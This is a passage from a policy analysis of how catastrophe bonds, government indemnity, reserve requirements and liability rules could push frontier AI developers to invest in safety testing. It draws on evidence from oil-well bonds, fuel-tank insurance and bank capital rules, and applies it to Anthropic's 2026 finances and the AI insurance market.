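- If a defined AI disaster happens, the separate company releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it.
- If no such disaster happens, the investors get their money back when the bond ends.

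The developer does not have to repay investors after a disaster, so the bond encourages testing only if the coupon changes with the developer's behavior. AI Frontiers proposes an independent Catastrophic Risk Index, similar to a credit rating, that would raise the coupon for developers with weaker safety practices.

The coupon could be a powerful incentive if the index were accurate. Investors demand higher returns for risks they understand poorly. AI Frontiers estimates a coupon of 10% to 14%, which is five to seven times the yearly expected loss of 2%. If that ratio held as the risk changed, each dollar of expected loss that a developer prevented would save it five to seven dollars. A $500 million bond would then encourage $32 million to $36 million of testing, as much as a reserve of $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion. But the index would have to distinguish a 1% chance of disaster from a 0.3%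 chance, and METR's reviewers could not be that precise even though they had far better access than investors would have.

The high coupon also makes these bonds an expensive source of compensation. A $500 million bond would cost $50 million to $70 million a year, of which about $10 million pays for expected losses. Holding the same sum in reserve would cost $15 million a year at the 3% rate used earlier. AI Frontiers suggests that five leading developers might together support $350 million to $500 million of cover at first, at most 5% of the damage in the running example.

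The disaster is also hard to define. A trigger based on court awards is accurate but may take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to resources above some threshold, allows faster payment but might miss a real catastrophe or be set off by a harmless incident. A trigger based on losses across the industry avoids arguments about which model was responsible, but it spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness over the others. AI Frontiers suggests moving the money into escrow after a measurable event and paying it out once a court confirms liability. An AI disaster would probably also cut the value of any AI shares that investors own.

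### A government indemnity

No private guarantor could pay for the very largest disasters. Trout (*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, 2024) therefore proposes that the government insure developers and charge them according to risk. Anyone using more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run. The government would cover the losses from a disaster, as it might have to anyway if it rescued victims or the industry.

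Because developers pay in advance, the fee can reflect harm that nobody could compensate afterwards. An accurate fee for the $50 million gamble would be $1 billion, or 1% of $100 billion, so the developer would decline the gamble. The fee could in principle reflect the risk of human extinction, after which a reserve would be useless. Trout prefers the fee to Weil's punitive damages because it does not depend on courts finding a smaller accident that resembles the catastrophe, and because developers can see more directly from it which dangers to reduce.

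The difficulty is setting the fee. The government would estimate how bad various disasters would be and survey experts, including the developers, on how likely each disaster is. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that are more common than the respondents collectively predicted. Under certain conditions, each expert does best by answering honestly if most others do the same. To stop developers from understating their own risk, the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

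The method rewards honest answers, but nobody can check them against disasters that have not happened. If most experts share a mistaken view, the fee will be wrong even if they all answer honestly. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing and that the government would have to punish collusion.

Trout would spend the fees on AI programs in the public interest, including safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to those with many separate contributors. This could help with research that benefits every developer but none would fund alone. But developers might prefer projects that seem likely to lower their fees over those likely to uncover new dangers.

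Under the nuclear scheme, the government set each plant's indemnity fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate. As Trout observes, this could affect how large a plant an operator built but not how safely the operator ran it. He recommends that the AI fee depend on computing power, and his sample survey question is about the risk from any model trained with a given amount of it. The AI scheme would have the same fault unless the survey also covered each developer's own precautions.

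Suppose the experts judged that models of a certain size had a 1% chance of causing the $10 billion accident, and the government charged $100 million for each. A developer with full indemnity would pay that fee whether it tested or not, so it would save money by not testing. Without testing, the real chance of an accident would be 10%, and the government would collect $100 million to cover $1 billion of expected harm. To get the developer to spend even $23 million on testing, the government would have to make it bear the first $1 billion of any loss.

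## Evidence from industries and experiments

Governments have long required oil producers, fuel tank owners and banks to hold bonds, insurance or capital against losses, and economists have measured how these companies responded. The evidence is strongest on which companies stay in business, weaker on how much care they take, and weakest on how much risk they choose.

### Leaving hazardous work to small firms

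If companies respond to liability as Shavell's model predicts, hazardous work should shift toward firms with little to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins tested this prediction in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990). During the 1970s, the United States began to enforce liability more aggressively for slow-acting dangers, such as workplace carcinogens. A small firm can pay out its profits each year and have little left when workers fall ill decades later. Ringleb and Wiggins compared more and less hazardous industries and estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small US corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

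Their result concerns who does dangerous work and gives little evidence of how carefully anyone does it. It is also open to doubt because dangerous industries may have gained small firms for other reasons. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, makes this criticism of most earlier research on the problem. It also applies to Alberini and Austin (2002), who compared toxic releases across US states and found that accidents were less likely under strict liability than under negligence rules, except among the smallest firms. Those firms may have been an exception because they could not pay, but they may also have had less experience or skill.

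*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) has a better comparison. In 1998 the US Supreme Court narrowed the conditions under which a parent company must pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution. Some regional courts already applied a narrow rule, so the decision added more protection for parents in some regions than in others. Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9% relative to the rest. The cause seems to be lower investment in pollution control, since production did not rise to match.

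This is direct evidence about how much care companies take, and it supports making an AI company liable for whatever its subsidiary cannot pay. But the evidence comes from toxic chemicals that factories emit every year, in amounts they report themselves. A parent company that saves money on routine pollution may behave differently when the danger is a single disaster that would also ruin its own reputation.

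### Bonds for Texas oil and gas producers

The best evidence on compulsory bonds comes from Texas, where about 5,300 firms produced oil or gas in 2001, most with less than $1 million in annual revenue. Drilling can pollute groundwater, and a blowout, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, can cost tens of millions of dollars. Firms are supposed to plug a well with cement when it stops producing. If a firm goes bankrupt first, the state inherits an "orphan" well. In 2001 and 2002, Texas failed to collect about two-thirds of the penalties it imposed on oil and gas firms, mostly because the firms had gone out of business with nothing left.

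In June 2001, Texas legislators voted to make every producer post a bond. Previously, a firm with a clean record could pay $100 a year instead, and firms chose this option in 76% of license renewals. The new bonds were small: a firm could post $25,000 if it had up to ten wells, $50,000 if it had 11 to 99, and $250,000 if it had more. Almost all firms bought the bond from a surety, which usually charged 1% to 2.5% of the bond's face value each year but could charge 15% or more if the firm was financially weak or had a poor safety record. A $25,000 bond cost $500 a year at 2% and $3,750 at 15%.

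Each firm had to comply when its annual license came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when the firm had first applied for a license, so firms could not choose to comply later. This allowed Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, to compare firms that already needed a bond with similar firms that did not yet. The table gives the main results, mostly from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*.

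| Outcome | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all firms leaving the industry | Up 5.3 to 6.6 percentage points | The period just before the rollout |
| Exit rate, smallest fifth of firms | From 16.5% to 28.3% | The previous year |
| Exit rate, largest fifth of firms | From 7.0% to 7.1% | The previous year |
| Output of the smallest 80% of firms | Down about 5% | Small firms that did not need a bond yet |
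| Orphan wells per lease left by departing firms | Down 65% | Firms that left in the previous three years |
| Violations of water protection rules per lease | Down 25% | The three years before the law |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 69% | The five years before the law |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 51% | The change in Louisiana |

The findings on exit are the most convincing. Exits jumped when the rollout began and fell back when it ended, the effect got steadily smaller as firm size increased, and there was no similar jump in Louisiana. The firms that left also tended to have worse environmental records.

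Boomhower found that most of the production small firms gave up moved to larger firms with better records. During the rollout, 12.8% of the better leases held by the smallest 60% of firms passed to another operator, compared with 3.9% in nearby years. Some high-cost production stopped, but that production may have done more harm than good. The rule therefore seems to have excluded firms without losing much valuable production.

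It is harder to tell whether the remaining firms became more careful. Boomhower explains that if a surety cannot observe a firm's care, the bond works like a tax that drives out some firms but gives the others no reason to improve. Violations could have dropped because careless firms left or because the remaining firms took more care. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that violations fell noticeably among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones, but also that the small drillers with the worst records had left. The drop in orphan wells is better evidence of care, because a departing firm decides whether to plug its wells. But the firms that left after the rollout had managed to obtain a bond, so they were probably more responsible to begin with.

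The estimated fall in blowouts is large but doubtful. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to firms, so the estimate compares statewide totals. The dissertation shows that the small producers responsible for a fifth of the state's output had about 40% of its blowouts. Even if the bond had prevented all of those, blowouts would have fallen by about 40%, which is less than either estimate. Large firms, which barely reacted to the rule in other ways, must have had fewer blowouts too, perhaps for unrelated reasons. The comparison with Louisiana is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 5% to one of about 97%.

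The bonds' large effect is surprising given how small they were, because in the running example a developer with too little at stake does not test at all. The Texas rule probably worked because sureties examined each firm, charged the riskiest ones several times as much, and sometimes demanded collateral. Its success is therefore stronger evidence for having an outsider with money at risk judge each company than for making companies hold their own reserves.

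### What small bonds left undone

More than two decades later, Texas still had nearly 8,900 inactive wells with no established owner, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). At least eight had burst since October 2024, spilling brine and costing the state millions of dollars. Legislators have since passed a tougher law on plugging old wells, and regulators must start enforcing it in September 2027.

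Part of the explanation is that the bonds cover only a fraction of the cost. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the typical cost of plugging a well at $20,000 to $180,000. Even at the low end, a firm with 99 wells would need about $2 million to plug them all, but the 2001 schedule required only a $50,000 bond. The required sum did not rise when such a firm added wells within its band, although a surety had reason to charge more for the extra risk. The University of Michigan's Ford School likewise reports that the sums states require are often too low to make companies plug their wells.

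Owners can also sell a well before they have to pay to plug it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, studied hundreds of thousands of transfers of US wells between 1992 and 2023. Wells that earned little were especially likely to be transferred, and they tended to go to firms with low revenue. Transferred wells went on to produce about as much as similar wells that were not transferred, which suggests that the transfers did not happen just because small firms can run old wells more cheaply and for longer. The new owners were also less likely to plug the wells.

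The sellers may have picked wells that would have been troublesome anyway, so the transfers may not have caused all of the difference. Still, the pattern fits a company passing its liabilities to a buyer who cannot pay them. An AI developer might do the same by selling an aging model that still has users.

### Insurance for underground fuel tanks

Since the late 1980s, US law has required gas stations and other owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay at least $1 million per leak. Many states set up public funds to provide this coverage. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, however old or leaky it was, and fuel taxes paid for the rest. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995.

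*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in Michigan with leaks in Illinois and Indiana, which kept their public funds.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | Public fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
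| Indiana | Public fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules forced owners to upgrade or close old tanks by 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites a year than Illinois's. Across about 26,000 sites and eight years, that amounts to roughly 3,200 fewer leaks and about $400 million less in cleanup costs.

Private insurers gave tank owners a clear financial reason to choose safer equipment. In 2004 one large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Over 30 years, the lower premiums for a double-walled tank were worth about $5,300, and the tank cost about $3,000 more to buy. In 1997 one insurer would not cover a typical 1975 steel system at any price, and two others charged about four times as much for it as for a new fiberglass one. This is close to the case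 in which an insurer can judge how careful an owner is and set the premium to match, except that these insurers mostly judged the equipment, whose age and walls they could check far more easily than an owner's daily habits.

Michigan's result could reflect owners taking more care or the worst owners closing. The number of active sites fell by about 61% in both Michigan and Illinois, so a difference in the overall closure rate cannot explain the result. Yin and colleagues conclude that private insurance led owners to close or replace the tanks most likely to leak. It is hard to tell how much each response contributed, because installation dates are missing for 53% of tanks in Illinois and 64% in Indiana.

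Owners with private insurance might also have failed to report leaks, since reporting one raised their premium by 10% to 20%. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely because the fine for concealment was $11,000 a day, inspectors visited regularly, and anyone buying the site would normally test the soil. AI incidents leave no equivalent of contaminated soil for a buyer to find, so an insurer that raised premiums after each reported incident would have more reason to worry that developers were not reporting them.

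A more serious doubt is that Michigan started with more leaks and older tanks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's without any change in insurance, it would have reached about 3.5 per 100 sites. The actual rate of 2.56 would then represent about 2,000 avoided leaks instead of 3,200. Only one state made the switch, and the published margins of error account for mistakes in recording leaks but not for other differences between states. Private insurance probably reduced leaks, but by an uncertain amount.

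The Michigan comparison shows the value of prices that vary with risk. It does not show how insurance performs against a reserve or against no cover, because Michigan's owners had insurance before and after the change. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that insurance can work for fuel tanks where fines and safety mandates do not. Small firms escape fines through bankruptcy, and firms also ignore the mandates.

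### How banks met higher capital requirements

Bank capital rules are a closer match for the frontier AI industry in one respect, because they apply to large companies that choose how much risk to take. In 2011 the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, unexpectedly told a group of large banks to raise their core capital to 9% of their risk-weighted assets by mid-2012. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, with riskier ones counted more heavily. The regulator chose the biggest banks in each country, so it included some banks in small countries but left out banks of similar size in large ones.

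Gropp, Mosk, Ongena and colleagues (2019) used this overlap in *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements*. They found that the selected banks reached the higher ratio mainly by reducing their risk-weighted assets, and did not raise more equity than the other banks. The selected banks lent less to businesses and households, and firms that depended on them for credit grew more slowly.

A bank can improve its capital ratio by raising capital or by reducing its risk-weighted assets, and the European banks chose to reduce their assets. An AI developer would have a similar choice under a risk-based reserve, though not under a fixed reserve of $1.67 billion. It could avoid raising money by withdrawing its most dangerous system, which may be what the regulator wants, or by cutting useful work that is scored as risky. But the banks faced their requirement during a debt crisis, when selling new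 shares was unusually expensive, so a developer with eager investors might raise the money instead.

Banks can also shrink the bottom of the ratio by underestimating the risk of their loans. From 2007, German banks could use their own models to estimate that risk, and hence the capital they needed. They moved their loans to the new system in stages, so for a time the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard rules. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig report that the banks' estimates of default rates were half a percentage point to one percentage point too low. Loans under the banks' own models defaulted more often than loans under the standard rules but required less capital.

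The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. They also understated risk more when they had more to gain. The financial crisis alone would not explain why banks charged more for loans they rated as safer, although it fell within this period and its defaults surprised many honest forecasters.

This is the best field evidence that a risk-based requirement can change what companies report as well as what they do. Researchers found the problem by comparing the forecasts with the results, which was possible because thousands of borrowers defaulted. If AI developers understated the chance of a disaster by a similar amount, a regulator might have no failures to compare with the estimates.

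### Experiments with limited stakes

In laboratory experiments, researchers can observe choices that would otherwise be hidden, because they record every decision. In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, Angelova, Armantier, Attanasi and colleagues (2014) had participants play firms that could pay to reduce the chance of an accident that would harm a third party. They varied the liability rule (no liability, strict liability or negligence) and whether the firm could pay for all the damage.

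In the experiment, strict liability and negligence worked equally well, and both led to more investment in safety than no liability. Whether the firm could pay in full made no difference. This is not necessarily evidence against reserves, because the theory predicted the same result for the sums in the experiment. Once a player has enough at stake to cross the threshold for investing, having more at stake doesn't change the choice. The same applies to a test that informs a release decision.

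Participants with no liability paid for safety much more often than the theory predicted, which left less room for liability to increase safety spending. People may dislike hurting others even when it costs them nothing. Some AI developers surely feel the same, and a model that assumes purely financial motives would then overstate both the danger without a reserve and the benefit of adding one. But AI developers also answer to investors and fear losing a market to a rival, so they may be less willing to pay for safety than students or volunteers playing for small sums.

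In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han paired participants online to act as competing technology companies and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

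Unsafe choices created a risk that the winner would lose everything, including the prize. A player who always chose unsafe development faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk. The experiment therefore varied something like the expected loss that a reserve is meant to increase.

The researchers preregistered a prediction that players would choose safety more often with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, but the players did not. The table shows how often players made unsafe choices after the first round, and what a player could expect to earn in a nine-round game against a rival who always chose safety.

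| Maximum risk | Observed share of unsafe choices | Points from always playing safe | Points from one unsafe choice | Points from always playing unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

The earnings help explain why the extra risk had so little effect. Against a cautious rival, a single unsafe choice won the whole prize instead of half, and in a nine-round game it carried only a ninth of the maximum risk. Against a rival who was always unsafe, a player who stayed safe would earn about 5 points, while one who was also always unsafe would expect about 7, even with a maximum risk of 90%. A higher penalty made it unprofitable to be unsafe in every round against a safe rival, but players still had a reason to make a first unsafe choice.

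Players chose unsafe development less often in the 60% and 90% groups than in the 10% group, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, so they recruited its players at a different time. About 69% of the players in the 10% group were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The gap of about eight percentage points was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for players' backgrounds.

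A rival's behavior predicted players' choices better than the level of risk did. A player whose opponent had just made an unsafe choice had roughly twice the odds of making one too. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. Neither result was among the registered predictions, and each player's choices influenced the other's, so the experiment does not prove that one unsafe choice caused the next. But the pattern fits the earlier example of two developers that each do best by copying the other.

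The experiment leaves out the main reason for requiring reserves, which is to ensure that developers can pay for harm to others. An accident hurt only the player who caused it, and that player could lose only a few pounds. The experiment is most useful as a warning that when the prize for winning is large, increasing a player's own losses from an accident may affect risk-taking less than changing what rivals do.

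### Frequent leaks and rare disasters

The strongest field studies rely on frequent accidents. Michigan had around 700 fuel leaks a year even after the switch to private insurance, enough for researchers to detect a difference of one or two leaks per 100 sites. Frontier AI would provide far less data. If developers made 30 major releases a year and each had a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, the expected number of accidents over ten years would be three. A reserve requirement that halved the risk would reduce that number to 1.5. But even if the requirement had no effect, there would be a 20% chance of no more than one accident in that decade, so a good record would be weak evidence that the requirement worked.

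Insurers face the same shortage of evidence. Tank insurers could use decades of leaks to estimate how much a double wall reduced the risk, but AI insurers cannot yet say how much a particular evaluation reduces the chance of a disaster. A new model may also fail in a way that no earlier one did, whereas rust is a familiar problem in steel tanks. Insurance may still help, since the nuclear insurers that Trout describes have inspected plants usefully without many meltdowns to study. But the tank results are not a good reason to expect a similar drop in AI accidents.

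Near misses could supply some of the missing data, provided the regulator learned of them. If they were ten times as common as disasters, the same 30 releases a year would produce about 30 near misses in a decade, and it would be much easier to notice if the rate halved.

The evidence from Texas and Michigan applies best to safety measures that an outsider can check. Most of the improvement there probably came from steps such as plugging wells and replacing tanks, which an inspector can verify. The nearest equivalents in AI are access controls, incident logs and a working system for shutting a model down, all of which a surety or insurer could already require. Neither study shows that financial pressure improves work whose quality is hard to judge, such as a search for unknown dangers in a new model.

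### Small firms and very large ones

The Texas bond pushed out firms with tiny revenues and had no visible effect on exit among the largest fifth, but a company's size matters only in relation to the harm it could do. A driller with $1 million in revenue could cause a blowout costing tens of millions. An AI developer with $5 billion in assets that courts could seize might cause $100 billion of harm, which would leave it about as unable to pay. The incentive problem that Ringleb and Wiggins, and Akey and Appel, describe could therefore arise at a very large AI company.

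Surety bonds suit AI developers less well than the similarity of the problem suggests, because a surety has little reason to examine the tests of a developer rich enough to repay it. In Texas, sureties were wary of financially weak firms, which also caused most of the trouble. The smallest producers, which together accounted for a fifth of output, were responsible for almost all the orphan wells and 95% of the rule violations.

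In AI, unlike in Texas, larger companies may be more dangerous than small ones, because the companies with the most money build the most capable models. The policy that improved the mix of firms in Texas could therefore worsen it in AI by driving out small developers whose systems could do little damage.

When a small Texas driller left, its oil stayed in the ground and a larger company could pump it. If a small AI developer closes, a rival may hire its engineers or buy its models, but an unusual line of research might end. The small loss from excluding firms in Texas is therefore a poor guide to the loss in AI.

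For risk-taking, the bank studies are the closest match because they concern large companies with expert staff and a strong interest in how regulators measure them. They suggest that AI developers would respond quickly to a risk-based requirement, partly by improving their scores without making their systems safer. None of the field studies measures whether a company with more to lose avoids risks that could cause far more damage than it could pay for. The Texas and Michigan figures show how often things went wrong, so they would hardly reflect a change in the worst possible outcome.

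## What a requirement would meet at frontier AI companies in 2026

The best reserve in the running example is $1.67 billion, or $5 billion if it must also deter the risky release. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A developer with that much to lose would spend the full $46 million on testing without a reserve requirement if it still had the money after an accident and courts made it pay, but both conditions are doubtful at a real company.

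### What Anthropic owns and owes

In its November share offering, Anthropic sold 956.35 million shares at $83 each and raised another $26 billion from technology companies, IT-Online's *Anthropic valued at $2trn in record IPO* (2026) reports. Adding that total of about $105 billion to its September cash would give the company roughly $237 billion, before fees and spending since September. Even at the end of June, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with more cash, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*.

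A $5 billion reserve would take about 2% of that money, and setting it aside would give Anthropic no more to lose than before.

The company's spending commitments are a better argument for a reserve. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the total at $900.9 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic must pay for much of this computing whether or not it uses it. If a disaster drove customers away, the company would still have to pay many of these bills with less income.

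Victims would then compete with suppliers for the same money. Suppose a bankrupt developer has $150 billion left, owes victims $100 billion and owes suppliers $400 billion. If victims and suppliers rank equally, each receives 30 cents on the dollar, so the victims collect $30 billion. Suppliers could reduce their claims by renting the unused computers to someone else, although demand might have fallen across the industry.

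In that example, a separate $5 billion reserve for victims would raise the amount they collect to only about $33 billion. A law that paid victims before suppliers would give them the full $100 billion without requiring anyone to set money aside. It would also give suppliers a reason to check how carefully the developer tests, and some, such as Google and Microsoft, know enough about AI to do so. But suppliers would charge more for the risk of not being paid, and some might demand payment in advance.

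Neither rule does much to change the owners' incentives, because they lose everything in the bankruptcy whichever creditors come first.

### A valuation is not a reserve

At the offer price of $83, Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue. Victims of a disaster could not seize those shares because they belong to investors, whose other assets are protected by limited liability. The company could sell new shares to pay damages, but only at the post-disaster price. If the disaster cut the company's value by 95%, victims would get only about $55 billion even if they received every existing share.

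A high valuation can still deter a company from taking risks, because the owners would lose that value in a disaster even if nobody else received it. At Anthropic's valuation of $1.1 trillion, a 1% chance of losing everything costs its owners $11 billion on average, so they would refuse the $50 million gamble even without a reserve.

But the rewards for taking risks have grown along with the company. If a risky release would raise the share price by 2%, the owners would gain $22 billion, twice their expected loss. In general, they can expect to profit from such a release whenever the percentage gain in value exceeds the chance of losing everything. Anthropic's shares rose 34% between the offer and the first public trade, so a 2% gain for beating a rival is plausible. Putting another $5 billion of the owners' money in reserve would add only $50 million to their expected loss.

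The people who control a company may also come to own much less of it than they do now. Anthropic's seven founders hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Mint reports that each founder can sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the offering and still have a say in how that share's votes are cast. Founders who have pledged most of their shares to charity may still care about the share price for the charity's sake. But a reserve that belongs to the company would cost them less personally as they gave up their stock.

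### What insurers will cover

Anthropic warned investors in its registration statement that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the National Law Review. The company also said that it might be unable to buy insurance for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

The policies on sale support that warning. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said in the same article that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500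 million loss from one company. Insurers worry more that a fault in one widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once.

| Sum | Amount |
|---|---|
| Munich Re's limit for errors by AI models | $50 million |
| Loss from one company that insurers could absorb, in Kalinich's view | $400–500 million |
| Best reserve for testing alone in the running example | $1.67 billion |
| Reserve that deters the $50 million gamble | $5 billion |
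| Anthropic's commitments due within 12 months | $69.8 billion |
| Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, September 30 | $131.8 billion |
| All of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments | $895.4 billion |
| Anthropic's shares at the offer price | $1,100 billion |

An insurer that can lose at most $50 million has little reason to study a $10 billion accident. In the running example, the first $1 million of testing prevents almost $100 million of expected harm but saves that insurer only about $500,000. Insurers often test a model before covering it, and some buyers treat the policy as a sign that an outsider has examined the product. But insurers are more likely to test for common errors that lead to ordinary claims than for a rare disaster.

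Insurers can also exclude AI from the general liability policies that most businesses carry. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One form, CG 40 47, removes cover for physical harm and "advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright claims. Another, CG 40 48, removes cover only for advertising injury.

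These exclusions are widely available but not yet in common use. Hunton's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 filings of generative AI exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026, but describes the exclusions' rollout as limited. The insurer AIG told a regulator that it had no plans to use them immediately. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose AI exclusions.

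The exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI, but they could also change developers' incentives. A hospital that loses its insurance for AI errors has more reason to pay extra for a safer model, if it can tell which model is safer. But if a small uninsured company's AI agent injures a stranger, the company may be unable to pay, and the stranger will have to try to collect from the developer.

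### When harm does not lead to payment

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that a developer pays whenever its model causes an accident. Suppose instead that it pays with probability λ. A reserve of R million dollars then has the same effect on testing as a reserve of λR that always pays out, and spending on testing in the running example becomes

x = 10·ln(λR/100)

If harm leads to payment one time in five, a $1 billion reserve gives the developer the same incentive as a certain loss of $200 million. The developer then spends $7 million on testing, instead of the $23 million it would spend if harm always led to payment, and the chance of an accident rises from 1% to 5%.

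| Chance that harm leads to payment | Testing with $1 billion at stake | Chance of an accident | Testing with $10 billion or more at stake | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $23 million | 1% | $46 million | 0.1% |
| 50% | $16 million | 2% | $39 million | 0.2% |
| 20% | $7 million | 5% | $30 million | 0.5% |
| 10% | None | 10% | $23 million | 1% |

A larger reserve can make up for part of this. If a developer pays compensation in only one case in five, a $5 billion reserve brings testing back to $23 million, but holding it for a year costs $150 million instead of $30 million. Increasing the reserve above $10 billion has no further effect, because compensation cannot exceed the harm. At that rate of payment, even the richest developer would spend only $30 million on testing.

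At a company as rich as Anthropic, the odds of having to pay damages therefore limit spending on testing more than the money available does. In the example, raising those odds from 20% to 40% would increase its spending on testing from $30 million to $37 million, while a $5 billion reserve requirement would not increase it at all. Courts could also multiply damages by five to make up for the four in five cases in which the developer doesn't pay. A rich developer could pay the resulting $50 billion, but US courts rarely allow such a multiple without proof of serious misconduct.

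Uncertain payment also weakens the deterrent against risky releases. A developer that pays after only one disaster in five would need $25 billion at stake to refuse the $50 million gamble, rather than the $5 billion needed if it always paid.

### Why victims may not collect

A victim usually has to prove that a particular model caused the harm and that its developer was careless. If victims prove causation in half of cases, and carelessness in 40% of those, the result is the one payment in five.

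Tracing the cause of damage is hard because several companies shape what a model does. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few legal precedents settle whether the developer or the company running an AI agent must pay for damage the agent causes. Cyberattacks that use open-weight models are even harder to trace.

Investigators who rely on AI could make this worse. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) cites evidence that AI models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so a model used to check another's work may miss its errors. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, models professional services in which a provider promises to pay for failures. Under one set of his assumptions, shared mistakes lower the chance of proving a failure from 85% to 51%. In the running example, the same drop would reduce spending on testing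 with a $1 billion reserve from $21 million to $16 million.

Proving carelessness requires a standard of care, and Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* explains that lawyers have struggled to define one for software. Software companies also disclaim liability in their contracts, which can stop customers from suing but do not bind people who never agreed to them.

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, notes that the makers of self-driving systems avoided liability in most US crash cases until August 2025, when a jury found Tesla partly responsible for a death. The makers may have won earlier cases because human drivers ignored warnings, so those cases are an imperfect guide to cases about AI agents that act alone.

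When someone misuses a model, the developer may also defend itself by blaming the person who gave the instructions. According to Mint, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Many of them were probably rival laboratories training models on Claude's answers, which endangers nobody directly. Still, the estimate shows that a developer can earn a good deal from customers whom it would blame in court.

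The pending case *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings* may help settle who pays for misuse. A woman is suing over sexually explicit images that a chatbot made from photographs of her. She sued only the chatbot's developer, not the users who asked for the images (Stone, 2026, *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*).

A developer may test less for the dangers that are hardest to prove. Suppose it has $10 billion at stake and faces two separate risks that each follow the running example. It would pay 80% of the time for a fault in its own service, and 10% of the time for an attack by an anonymous customer. It would spend $44 million on testing for the fault and $23 million on testing for the attack, although both would do the same damage.

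### What strict liability would change

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, so in the example they would collect half the time instead of one time in five. A developer with a $1 billion reserve would increase its spending on testing from $7 million to $16 million, and a very rich developer would increase its spending from $30 million to $39 million. A larger reserve could not produce the very rich developer's increase.

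Victims would still have to prove causation, so legislators might also require developers to keep logs and show them to claimants. The estimates here assume that courts are bad at judging safety testing. Where courts judge it well, a negligence rule keeps the advantage described earlier.

Applying ordinary US product law to AI might not impose strict liability. Hyperdimensional explains that influential legal guidance from 1998 calls for weighing the risks of a product's design against its usefulness, which resembles a negligence test. Most failures of an AI model would count as design faults, since every customer receives the same model. Haykel adds that US courts typically treat standalone software as a service, which puts it outside product law. Lawmakers would have to state explicitly in a statute that a developer owes compensation however carefully it tested.

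### The law in Europe

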